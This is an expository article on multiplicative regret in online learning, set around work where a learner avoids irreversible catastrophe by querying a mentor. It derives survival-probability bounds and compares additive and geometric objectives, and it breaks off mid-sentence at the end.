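# Multiplicative objectives for maximizing the probability of never suffering catastrophe

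## What counts as catastrophe, payoff and regret

The usual way to score a learning system over a series of decisions is to add up the losses from each one. Suppose a surgical robot performs 9,999 operations perfectly and kills a patient in one other. If a death counts as a loss of 1 and a perfect operation as 0, the robot's average loss is 0.0001, and further good operations would lower it even though they cannot undo the death. Another possible score is the probability that the robot completes all 10,000 operations without a death. This is the product of the chances of getting through each operation, so a single low chance makes the whole product low, and no later success can raise it.

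Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) built a model of learning around this product in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first posted in February 2024 and published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. They define a catastrophe as an error that nobody can repair or make up for later. A sequel by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026), gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. Permanence matters more than size, so a trading program that loses a fortune and then earns it back has not had a catastrophe in this sense.

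### Learning over many rounds

In online learning an algorithm learns while it acts, with no separate training phase beforehand. The word "online" has nothing to do with the internet; it means that the algorithm must decide before it has seen all its inputs. A run lasts for T rounds, and T is called the horizon. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner observes its present situation, for instance a patient's scan.
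2. It chooses an action from a fixed list.
3. It receives a payoff for that action, along with some feedback.

After the last round an analyst compares the learner's total payoff with that of a benchmark.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the plainest version, which has no situation to observe. There are k actions, every payoff lies between 0 and a ceiling h, and once the learner has chosen, it sees what each action would have paid. The benchmark is the single action with the largest total in hindsight. Additive regret is the benchmark's sum minus the learner's:

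$$\text{additive regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{payoff}_t(\text{benchmark}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{payoff}_t(\text{learner})$$

Theorists use a benchmark because they want guarantees that hold wherever the payoffs come from, even if an adversary sets them. If the adversary sets them all to zero, no learner can earn anything, so none has any regret. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and its extension to repeated games to James Hannan in 1957.

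A no-regret algorithm is one whose additive regret is sublinear: it grows more slowly than T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. The name is a little misleading, since the total may still grow without limit. Exponential weights, a standard algorithm, shows how far apart the two can be. It keeps a weight for each action, raises the weight when the action pays well, and draws its next action at random in proportion to the weights. Hartline gives a bound on its expected regret per round of

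$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on total regret is about 167 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.017 per round. Over a million rounds, the total rises to about 1,665, but the average falls to about 0.0017 per round. The guarantee for 10,000 rounds therefore allows more than a hundred rounds in which the learner gets 0 and the benchmark gets 1, which could mean more than a hundred deaths if the rounds are operations.

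The learner draws its action at random because an adversary could exploit predictable choices by giving the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1 in every round. The learner would then earn nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least T/2. To prevent this, exponential weights gives every action some chance of selection in every round, however badly that action has done so far. This does little harm as long as the worst action loses at most h and its effects don't carry over to the next round.

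### Policies, bandits and traps

When situations differ from round to round, a single fixed action is a poor benchmark for the learner. A better one is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

Problems also differ in how much feedback the learner gets. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that in online prediction the learner sees the outcome whatever it predicted, so it never has to give up a good prediction to gain information. A learner facing a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, sees only the payoff of the machine it played, so it can learn about an action only by trying it. The foreword to Orabona's book gives an example between these two, a spam filter whose users report mistakes only on the mail that reaches their inbox.

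In the simplest bandits, such as Hartline's model, an action affects only the payoff of its own round. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can also affect which options are available later. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (Tuynman and Ortner, 2022) gives the standard definition, in which each action yields a random reward and moves the learner to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A trap is a state, or a group of states, that has poor reward and that the learner cannot leave.

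A learner that starts without information cannot reliably avoid traps. In the smallest example, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", the learner first chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) gives a similar example with three states and two actions. If either action is equally likely to be the right one, no algorithm can bring its expected regret over T rounds below T/2, even if it knows everything else about the process, because the first choice is wrong half the time and the learner then loses reward in every round until the end. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis, has a version with two possible environments, in which every policy has regret proportional to the horizon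 in at least one of them.

### The assumption that errors are recoverable

A no-regret guarantee for an MDP therefore requires an assumption that either rules out traps or gives the learner a way to avoid them. Tuynman and Ortner explicitly assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, because with unbounded rewards a learner could miss a single enormous one. They also assume that the learner can always recover from a wrong action. Formally, the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

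How hard recovery is enters their results as the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps; D is that number for the worst pair. The regret of UCRL2, a well-known algorithm for such problems, grows at most in proportion to

$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with S states and A actions. One can read D as the price of a mistake, since a wrong turn costs roughly the steps needed to get back. The harder a bad region is to leave, the larger D becomes. With a trap it is infinite, and the bound no longer limits anything.

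Resets achieve the same end by periodically returning the learner to the start, whatever it has done. In Hartline's model, recoverability needs no separate assumption because nothing carries over from one round to the next. Some researchers assume the problem away less obviously, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out, by comparing the learner with the reference policy only on the states the learner reaches. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad and it incurs no further regret.

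These assumptions are harmless in many applications of online learning. Orabona lists predicting clicks on banners and routing traffic through a network, and a badly chosen banner only loses a click. A robot in a simulator can return to its starting position without penalty. A surgical robot's mistake can kill a patient, but the bounded-loss model treats it the same way, as a loss of 1 followed by another round with a new patient.

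Practical algorithms also seem to depend on recoverability. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested a range of reinforcement learning methods on a hazard that was made progressively harder to escape, including several methods designed to work without resets or under safety constraints. As reversibility fell, the trap steadily absorbed all the reset-free and safety methods, while baselines with resets kept learning. Learned recovery behavior worked after small deviations but failed once the hazard's pull exceeded the force the agent could apply. This is one benchmark with one kind of physical trap, but the failure is what one would expect from the theory.

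### Payoff as a chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell keep the round-by-round protocol and change the meaning of the numbers. The payoff in round t, written $\mu_t$, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The condition is what makes multiplication legitimate. The chance of surviving two rounds is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second given that one survived the first, and so on up to T:

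$$\text{survival probability} = \mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

Payoffs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a survival probability of 0.72. The rounds need not be independent, because each factor already accounts for the past.

The risk in round t is $r_t = 1 - \mu_t$, and the total risk is the sum of the risks over all T rounds. When the total risk is small, it is close to the probability of a catastrophe. It is not a probability, though, because it can exceed 1. For example, twenty rounds with a risk of 0.1 each have a total risk of 2.

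The benchmark in this model is a mentor, a supervisor with a fixed policy, such as a surgeon who oversees the robot. Some operations are dangerous whoever performs them, and a comparison with the mentor does not charge the learner for danger that the mentor would have run as well. The mentor need not be the best surgeon possible. Multiplicative regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the learner's:

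$$\text{multiplicative regret} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{learner})$$

If the mentor's actions would avoid catastrophe for the whole run with probability 0.95 and the learner's with probability 0.90, the multiplicative regret is 0.05. Each probability is a product of the payoffs from each round, calculated over the situations that the learner meets. A reckless action lowers the payoff of its own round, and that factor stays in the product to the end, so the learner is still penalized for it, unlike under the similar but lenient scoring that let an agent in Hell pass.

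Both papers also use the name "multiplicative regret" for the quantity they get by taking the logarithm of each product before subtracting, and averaging over the randomness. Log regret is a clearer name. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the papers use it to match earlier work on prediction. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so their bounds on log regret require that no payoff falls below some positive minimum.

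When the objective is a product instead of a sum, sublinear regret is no longer enough. The average risk per round can shrink toward zero and still add up over a long run until a catastrophe is nearly certain. Plaut and his coauthors therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows. Against an optimal mentor, total regret can never fall during a run. But T is the length of the whole run, which the learner knows in advance, so a learner that has to last a million rounds can be more cautious than one that has to last 10,000. If total regret were $1/\sqrt{T}$, the shorter run would end with 0.01 and the longer one with 0.001. Plaut and his coauthors hold additive regret to the same standard. For these payoffs, they interpret it as the total amount of irreversible damage, as opposed to the chance of a single catastrophe.

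The learner also gets much less feedback than in the standard model. Under full feedback, it learns in every round how each action would have done. Here it gets feedback only when it queries the mentor. Before the learner acts, the mentor replies with the action it would take in the present situation, but not with how risky that action is. The number of queries must grow more slowly than T, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

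The learner never observes the payoff, because nobody does in practice. After an operation, we know whether the patient died, but not whether the chance of death was one in a thousand or one in a million. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues grant that close calls may sometimes be detectable, but they consider it unrealistic to observe the exact probability. Trial and error is a poor substitute, because an action with a 0.001 risk of catastrophe looks exactly like a safe one in 999 out of 1,000 tries on average, and only a catastrophe would show the difference.

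Since the learner cannot ask about every situation, it has to carry over what the mentor did in one to others like it. The assumption that permits this is local generalization: an action that the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols, for any situations s and s′,

$$|\mu_t(s, \text{mentor's action in } s) - \mu_t(s, \text{mentor's action in } s')| \le L \times \text{distance}(s, s')$$

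for some constant L. The authors' example is a pair of X-rays, one with a spot of 3 mm and the other with a spot of 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer if the spots are otherwise alike. If the risk in fact jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded size as a plain number could violate the assumption, and a suitable description would have to place the two X-rays further apart.

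## How multiplying survival chances relates to adding up risks

The survival probability and the total risk are computed from the same risks, $r_1$ to $r_T$, but they can give very different impressions of a learner. Over a long run, a learner whose average risk per round looks negligible can have almost no chance of surviving every round.

### Why the rounds need not be independent

Let $q_t$ be the probability that no catastrophe happens in the first t rounds, with $q_0 = 1$. To survive t rounds, the learner has to survive the first t − 1 and then round t. Since $r_t$ is already conditional on surviving the earlier rounds,

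$$q_t = q_{t-1} \times (1 - r_t).$$

Using this for each round in turn gives the product of payoffs from the previous section, written in terms of risks:

$$q_T = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t).$$

The derivation doesn't assume that the rounds are independent, but each factor must use the risk in that round given survival so far. Suppose a policy controls a surgical robot whose sensor has a 50% chance of a hidden fault. The fault creates a 1% risk of catastrophe in each operation, and without it the robot is always safe. Over 100 operations, the robot survives with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$ if the sensor is faulty and 1 if it isn't, so the overall survival probability is the average, 0.683. Averaging the two risks first, to get 0.005 per operation, and then calculating $0.995^{100}$ incorrectly gives 0.606.

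The shortcut is wrong because survival is evidence about the sensor. After 99 safe operations, the chance that the sensor has a fault has fallen from 50% to 27%, so the risk in the hundredth operation is 0.0027 instead of 0.005. In general, the risk in round t given survival so far is

$$r_t = \frac{0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}}{1 + 0.99^{t-1}},$$

and the product of the 100 factors $1 - r_t$ is 0.683, as it should be.

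The same mistake can also make a policy look too safe. Suppose there is a bomb in one of ten boxes and the learner opens all ten. Each box has a 0.1 chance of holding the bomb, so multiplying the ten survival chances gives $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, but the learner is certain to find the bomb. Given that the earlier boxes were empty, the risks are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and so on up to 1. The last survival chance is therefore zero, which makes the product zero.

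Medical statisticians often deal with the robot's situation, which they call frailty. In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) imagine a trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. In the untreated group, carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at 0.1. The death rate for the whole group starts at 0.3 and falls toward 0.1 because the carriers die sooner, although no patient's own rate changes. By time 5, only 12% of the survivors are carriers. They warn against reading the group's rate as the risk that each patient faces. Similarly, a learner's $r_t$ may fall over a run because the dangerous versions of it have already failed, even if it has learned nothing.

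Uncertainty about a constant risk can greatly change the chance of surviving for a long time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses a result from Sozou (1998) about an agent that does not know its hazard rate, the rate at which it runs into catastrophe. If the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is $1/(1+kt)$. If the rate were known to equal k, the chance would be $e^{-kt}$. For k = 0.01 and t = 1,000, the chance of survival is 0.09 with the unknown rate and 0.00005 with the known one. Nearly all of the 0.09 comes from the possibility that the rate is much lower than its mean.

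### Bounds on survival

Rearranging the first equation gives $q_{t-1} - q_t = q_{t-1} r_t$. If we add this up over all rounds, the intermediate terms on the left cancel and only $q_0 - q_T$ remains:

$$1 - q_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_{t-1}\, r_t.$$

The chance of catastrophe is the sum, over all rounds, of the chance of surviving every earlier round times the risk in that round. Each term is the probability that the first catastrophe happens in that round.

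The total risk is the same sum without the weights $q_{t-1}$. It counts every round in full, including rounds the learner will probably not reach without a catastrophe. For the twenty rounds with a risk of 0.1 each, the total risk is 2, while the weighted sum gives the actual chance of catastrophe, 0.88.

Because no weight exceeds 1, the chance of catastrophe is at most the total risk, which gives a lower bound on survival. For an upper bound, note that the curve $e^{-x}$ is convex and touches the line $1 - x$ at zero, so it never dips below that line. Hence $1 - r_t \le e^{-r_t}$ in every round, and multiplying these inequalities together turns the exponents into a sum. Together, the bounds are

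$$1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t) \;\le\; \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right).$$

If the individual risks add up to 0.01, the chance of survival must lie between 0.99 and 0.99005, so the sum is enough for most purposes. If they add up to 2, the lower bound is −1, which is useless, but the upper bound still limits the chance of survival to about 0.135.

How the risk is distributed across rounds determines where the survival probability falls between the bounds. A single round with a risk of 0.5 gives a survival probability of 0.5, which is the lower bound. A thousand rounds with a risk of 0.0005 each have the same total risk but give 0.606, just under the upper bound of 0.607. An even distribution gives the highest survival probability for a given total, because two factors with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

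In continuous time, the upper bound becomes exact. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard formula from survival analysis, in which the chance of surviving to time t is $e^{-H(t)}$, where $H(t)$ is the hazard accumulated by then. The bound is not exact for separate rounds, because a round with risk r adds $-\ln(1-r)$ to the accumulated hazard, which is slightly more than r when r is small. A risk of 0.01 adds 0.01005, and a risk of 0.5 adds 0.69.

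### How small the total has to be

If the benchmark is perfectly safe, its payoff is 1 in every round. The learner's additive regret then equals its total risk, and its multiplicative regret equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for four levels of total risk.

| Total risk over T rounds | Average risk per round, T = 10,000 | Survival probability, T = 10,000 | Survival probability, T = 1,000,000 |
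|---|---|---|---|
| √T, in equal shares | 0.01 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| ln T | 0.0009 | at most 0.0001 | at most 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | at most 0.37 | at most 0.37 |
| T^(−1/3) | 0.000005 | at least 0.95 | at least 0.99 |

All four totals are sublinear, so a learner with any of them would count as no-regret. Standard algorithms typically have bounds of order √T, and ln T is possible in easier problems. At T = 10,000, a total of √T is 100, or a 1% risk in each round if spread evenly. At T = 1,000,000, the average risk falls to 0.1%, a tenfold improvement by the usual measure, but the chance of survival is 390 orders of magnitude lower. Spreading the same total less evenly across rounds would make survival even less likely.

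If the per-round risks add up to ln T, the probability of surviving all T rounds is at most $e^{-\ln T} = 1/T$, which falls as T grows. If the risks add up to 1 however large T is, this bound stays constant, but survival is still far from certain. The probability is about 0.37 if the risk is spread evenly over many rounds, and zero if one round carries all of it.

Only the last total falls as the horizon grows. Its exponent comes from the guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove for situations that a single number can describe. The table leaves out the guarantee's constants and a logarithmic factor, both of which matter at these horizons. Multiplying by ln T alone would raise the total at T = 10,000 from 0.046 to 0.43, so the guaranteed survival probability would be only 0.57. At a million rounds, it would be 0.86.

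A total risk of 0.01 is low enough to guarantee at least a 99% chance of survival, and by the upper bound any total above 0.01005 is too high. Over 10,000 rounds, that allows an average risk of about one in a million per round. Near-certain survival therefore requires the total to stay close to zero, not just to grow slowly.

### When the risks differ from run to run

The bounds apply to a given sequence of risks. A learner that chooses its actions at random, or meets random situations, faces a different sequence in each run, so the upper bound can't be applied to its average total risk. For example, a learner with a horizon of 10,000 might make one random choice at the start. With probability 0.02 it chooses an action with a risk of 0.5 and repeats it in every round; otherwise it takes no risk in any round. Its total risk is 5,000 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the average is 100, the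 same as in the first row of the table. But this learner survives with probability 0.98, because in the bad runs a catastrophe comes almost immediately, and the thousands of risky rounds after it add to the total without making the outcome any worse.

The lower bound, however, still holds after averaging because it is linear in the total risk, so the average chance of survival is at least 1 minus the average total risk. A small average total therefore guarantees a high average chance of survival, but a large one does not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

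There are two sound ways to handle random risks. One is to multiply the survival chances within each run and then average the products, as Plaut and colleagues do when they define expected multiplicative regret. The other is to use each round's risk given only that the learner has survived so far, as in the robot example. For the learner with the random start, that risk is 0.01 in the first round and roughly halves in each later round, so the total is about 0.02, which matches the true chance of catastrophe.

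Log regret is also sensitive to rare bad runs, because it averages the logarithms of the products, not the products. Against a perfectly safe mentor, the learner with the random start fails only 2% of the time but has a log regret of about 139. This sensitivity can only make the learner look less safe than it is. If log regret against such a mentor is at most ε, then average survival is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

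To show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, one has to show that the total is large in nearly every run. An argument in *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) makes this exact. That paper needs it for events taken in reverse order, but it works equally well forward in time. Leave aside risks of exactly 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on survival in every round at fair odds. If a catastrophe happens, the gambler loses everything; if not, the gambler's money grows by a factor of $1/(1-r_t)$. The bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth at the end is still one dollar. But in a run that survives, the final wealth is

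$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{1-r_t} \;\ge\; \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right).$$

A quantity that is never negative and has mean 1 reaches $e^c$ with probability at most $e^{-c}$. The probability that a learner's total risk reaches $c$ and the learner still survives is therefore at most $e^{-c}$. For example, if the total risk is at least 5 in 99% of runs, the learner survives with probability at most $0.01 + e^{-5}$, which is under 2%.

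### Comparison with an imperfect benchmark

With a perfectly safe benchmark, multiplicative regret is at most additive regret, since the chance of catastrophe is at most the total risk. Plaut and colleagues extend this to imperfect benchmarks in their Lemma B.3. Let $a_t$ be the benchmark's payoff in round t and $b_t$ the learner's, all between 0 and 1. If $a_t \ge b_t$ in every round, then

$$a_1 a_2\cdots a_T - b_1 b_2\cdots b_T \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-b_t).$$

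The proof is by induction on T. For a single round, the two sides are equal. For more rounds, let A and B be the benchmark's and the learner's products over the first T − 1 rounds. Then

$$a_T A - b_T B = (a_T - b_T)A + b_T(A - B).$$

Both differences on the right are nonnegative, because the benchmark is at least as safe in every round. A and $b_T$ are at most 1, so the right side is at most $(a_T - b_T) + (A - B)$. By the induction hypothesis, $A - B$ is at most the additive regret over the first T − 1 rounds, and adding $a_T - b_T$ gives the additive regret over all T. (At least one posted version of the paper has a slip at this step, where it multiplies the sum over earlier rounds by the last payoff instead of adding the payoff to it. The lemma is true all the same.)

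Repeating the split in every round gives an exact formula for multiplicative regret:

$$a_1 a_2\cdots a_T - b_1 b_2\cdots b_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_1\cdots a_{t-1})\,(a_t-b_t)\,(b_{t+1}\cdots b_T).$$

Each round's gap is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which is the benchmark's chance of surviving all earlier rounds times the learner's chance of surviving all later ones. If all the gaps are nonnegative, the weights cannot increase the sum. If some are negative, the weights may shrink those more than the positive ones, so the lemma can fail.

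Additive regret can be zero while multiplicative regret is positive, even with only two rounds. Suppose the benchmark's payoffs are 0.5 and 0.5, and the learner's are 1 and 0. Both sums are 1, so additive regret is 0. But the benchmark survives both rounds with probability 0.25 and the learner with probability 0, so multiplicative regret is 0.25. The formula gives the learner's first-round advantage zero weight because the learner is certain to fail in the second round. For the same reason, the two objectives can rank policies in opposite order.

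A real mentor will sometimes choose a riskier action than the learner, so the lemma's condition will not always hold. Plaut and colleagues get around this by replacing the learner's payoff with the mentor's whenever the learner's is higher, then applying the lemma to the reduced payoffs. This shows that multiplicative regret is at most the sum of the learner's shortfalls in the rounds where it was less safe than the mentor. In the two-round example, the only shortfall is 0.5 in the second round, which is more than the multiplicative regret of 0.25. The same sum also bounds additive regret, so a single calculation covers both objectives.

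The bound for log regret is looser. When a is larger than b, ln a − ln b is at most (a − b)/b, so if no payoff falls below some positive minimum $\mu_0$, log regret is at most the sum of the shortfalls divided by $\mu_0$. This is why $1/\mu_0$ appears in the bounds of Plaut and colleagues in the sequel.

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. If the mentor runs a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds and the learner a 2% risk, additive regret is 100, but multiplicative regret is about 10⁻⁴⁴ because both are practically certain to cause a catastrophe. Low multiplicative regret therefore doesn't show that the learner is safe unless the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better not to go ahead.

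### Infinite runs and longer runs

If no payoff is exactly zero, the product over an endless run stays above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum. Balázs, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, gives a short proof in the note *A product-sum lemma*. If the sum is infinite, the upper bound $\exp(-\sum r_t)$ is zero, and so is the product. If the sum is finite, the risks must shrink toward zero, so from some round $K$ onward they are small enough that $1 - r_t \ge e^{-2r_t}$. The product from round $K$ onward is then at least $\exp(-2\sum_{t \ge K} r_t)$, which is positive because the sum is finite. The finitely many earlier factors are also positive, so the whole product is positive.

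It is not enough for the risks to shrink toward zero, as two sequences with simple products show:

- If $r_t = 1/(t+1)$, the sum grows without limit, roughly like ln T. The product over T rounds is exactly $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero.
- If $r_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the infinite sum is about 0.64. The product over T rounds is exactly $(T+2)/(2T+2)$, which approaches one half.

A finite sum of risks guarantees only that the probability of survival is above zero. The second learner has a 1/2 chance of never causing a catastrophe. Most of its danger comes early. Its risk in the first round is 1/4, so even perfect safety from then on would have left its survival probability at 3/4.

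Independence is unnecessary here as well. The classical second Borel–Cantelli lemma assumes independence to conclude that infinitely many events happen when their probabilities have an infinite sum. *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel–Cantelli Lemma* (Biró and Curbelo, 2020) adapts a theorem by Bruss that removes this assumption by using the probability of each event given that none has happened before. The robot with the doubtful sensor shows why the conditioning matters. Its average risk, ignoring survival, is 0.005 in every round, and those averages add up to infinity. Yet it has a 50% chance of surviving forever, because its conditional risks add up to only about 0.69.

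The criterion for infinite runs applies to a single sequence of risks, whereas a total that shrinks with T describes a comparison between runs of different lengths, each with its own settings. For the total to approach zero as T grows, the average risk per round must shrink faster than 1/T. For example, if the total is $T^{-1/3}$, the average risk is $T^{-4/3}$, so a run 100 times as long needs an average risk about 460 times smaller.

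It is therefore important that the learner knows the horizon T in advance. In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues mention the doubling trick, a standard remedy for when it doesn't. The learner guesses a horizon, and each time the run outlasts the guess, it doubles the guess and restarts its algorithm. This works well for sublinear regret, but it cannot make a total go to zero, because the risk from the first stage stays in the total. It can, however, keep the total small. If a stage of N rounds contributes at most $N^{-1/3}$, then stages of N, 2N, 4N and so on contribute a total of at most about $4.85\,N^{-1/3}$. With a first stage of a million rounds, the total risk would stay below 0.05 however long the run continued.

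## When the two objectives rank policies differently

Adding payoffs and multiplying them can rank two policies in opposite order. Suppose a concentrated policy is safe in 99 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in one other, while an even policy runs a 2% risk in each of 100 rounds. The concentrated policy's payoffs add up to 99 and the even policy's to 98, so the sum favors the concentrated policy. The product favors the even policy, which avoids catastrophe in all 100 rounds with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 0.13, while the concentrated policy never does.

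### One dangerous round or many slightly dangerous ones

The reversal comes from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For any payoffs that are not negative,

$$(\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_T)^{1/T} \;\le\; \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \cdots + \mu_T}{T},$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the payoffs are equal. The left side is the geometric mean. Raising both sides to the power T shows that a policy with an average payoff of m survives with probability at most $m^T$. With payoffs adding up to 99, a policy could reach $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, if it spread its risk evenly. A higher sum therefore raises the ceiling on survival, but uneven risks can pull survival far below the ceiling.

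In this example, the two objectives rank the policies differently only if the risk is extremely uneven. If the concentrated policy had a 50% risk of catastrophe in each of two rounds, its payoffs would still add up to 99, but its probability of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.25, and both objectives would rank it higher.

When every individual risk is small, the two objectives rarely rank policies differently. If no risk exceeds 0.01, the accumulated hazard, which determines survival exactly, is within about 1% of the total risk. A policy whose total risk is more than 1% lower than another's, in relative terms, therefore also has the higher chance of survival. But even when they prefer the same policy, someone who adds risks and someone who multiplies survival probabilities might disagree about whether it is good enough to use. A total risk of 2 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.0002 per round,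 which sounds excellent, yet the policy will probably cause a catastrophe.

Economists use the geometric mean for a different purpose, to measure welfare in a way that accounts for fairness. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan et al., 2022) applies it to a clinical trial in which each round is a new patient and the payoff is how well the chosen drug works. The arithmetic mean over all patients can be high even if the first few were treated recklessly to gain information, whereas the geometric mean is more sensitive to the worst-off patients.

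Barman and colleagues define Nash regret as the best drug's mean payoff minus the geometric mean of the algorithm's expected payoffs. By the inequality above, Nash regret is never less than average regret. They give an algorithm whose Nash regret shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{k \log T / T}$ with k drugs. This is a strong welfare result, but the probability of surviving all T rounds is the geometric mean raised to the power T. A geometric mean of 0.999 over 10,000 rounds gives a survival probability of about 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues likewise note that the guarantee implies the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, but not that the total does.

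The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Barman and colleagues first average each round's payoff over the algorithm's random choices, and then multiply. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that this ignores how the payoffs within a single run depend on each other. Suppose two learners choose between a safe action, with payoff 1, and a fatal one, with payoff 0, for ten rounds. One flips a coin at the start and repeats the chosen action every round, while the other flips a new coin every round. Both have an average payoff of 0.5 in each round, so they have the same Nash regret. But the first survives all ten rounds with probability 0.5, and the second with probability of about 0.001.

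Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean within each run and averages afterwards. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* discussed a similar definition in 2023 but rejected it because a single round with zero reward makes the whole run's geometric mean zero. Ghosh confirms that if the best action has payoff 1 and some action has payoff 0, regret under the new definition is at least the probability that the learner ever tries the zero-payoff action. Ghosh avoids this problem by assuming that every action's payoff is above some positive minimum. That assumption is reasonable for a clinic comparing headache pills, but if a payoff of zero means that catastrophe is certain, the whole run should score zero.

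### Early and late catastrophes

The order of the factors doesn't change a product, so a given risk lowers the probability of survival by the same proportion whenever it comes. Order doesn't change the plain sum of payoffs either. But in many tasks a learner earns reward only until a catastrophe happens, and then the natural sum is the number of rounds it survives.

Over 100 rounds, a policy with a 50% risk of catastrophe in round 1 and none afterwards survives 50 rounds on average. A policy that is safe until round 100 and then runs a 60% risk survives 99.4 rounds on average, but it is less likely to survive all 100 rounds (0.4 against 0.5). The sum of payoffs ranks the two policies the same way as the probability of survival, at 99.5 for the first and 99.4 for the second, so the reversal comes entirely from counting rounds survived.

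A catastrophe in round t loses that round and all those after it, or T − t + 1 rounds. With $q_{t-1}$ for the chance of surviving the earlier rounds, as before,

$$\text{expected rounds survived} = T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_{t-1}\, r_t\,(T-t+1).$$

A catastrophe in round 1 thus subtracts 100 rounds from the total, while one in round 100 subtracts only one. As a result, counting rounds can favor a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe over one that is unlikely to. A policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe in the last round survives 99 rounds, while a policy with a 1.1% risk in the first round and none later survives 98.9 on average.

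Sometimes a late failure is much better than an early one. If each operation a robot performs saves a patient, and the only harm from failure is that the robot breaks for good, then only the number of operations matters. But the horizon is often just the point where an analyst stops counting. If a power plant melts down on the last day of a thirty-year evaluation, the score drops by one day, though the land around the plant may be uninhabitable for decades.

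### How much a second catastrophe matters

Some catastrophes end everything, but others leave the learner able to cause more. A surgical robot that has killed one patient can kill another. Let N be the number of catastrophes in a run. Someone who adds up harm wants the expected value of N to be low, and someone who wants to avoid catastrophe altogether wants a high probability that N is zero. Exponential utility connects the two goals. It favors the policy with the highest value of

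$$E\left[e^{-\lambda N}\right],$$

where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When λ is close to zero, $e^{-\lambda N}$ is approximately 1 − λN, so the best policy is the one with the lowest expected number of catastrophes. When λ is large, $e^{-\lambda N}$ is 1 if N is zero and almost 0 otherwise, so the expectation is close to the probability of having none. It exceeds that probability by at most $e^{-\lambda}$, so at λ = 7 the difference is already below 0.001.

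We can interpret λ by supposing that each catastrophe independently has probability $1 - e^{-\lambda}$ of being terminal, meaning that everything of value is lost. Then $E[e^{-\lambda N}]$ is the probability that no terminal catastrophe happens.

Now compare a policy that always causes one catastrophe with a gamble that causes none with probability 0.9 and twenty with probability 0.1. The gamble has a higher expected number, 2 against 1, but it avoids catastrophe 90% of the time and the other policy never does. Exponential utility gives them the values

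$$e^{-\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-20\lambda},$$

which are equal near λ = 0.085. Below that, the certain single catastrophe is better, and above it the gamble is. At the switching point, each catastrophe has a chance of about 8% of being terminal. One catastrophe for certain then carries the same 8% chance of losing everything as a 10% chance of twenty.

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, point out that exponential utility turns a sum into a product, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. If each round has at most one catastrophe, with a risk $r_t$ that doesn't depend on what happened earlier, this gives

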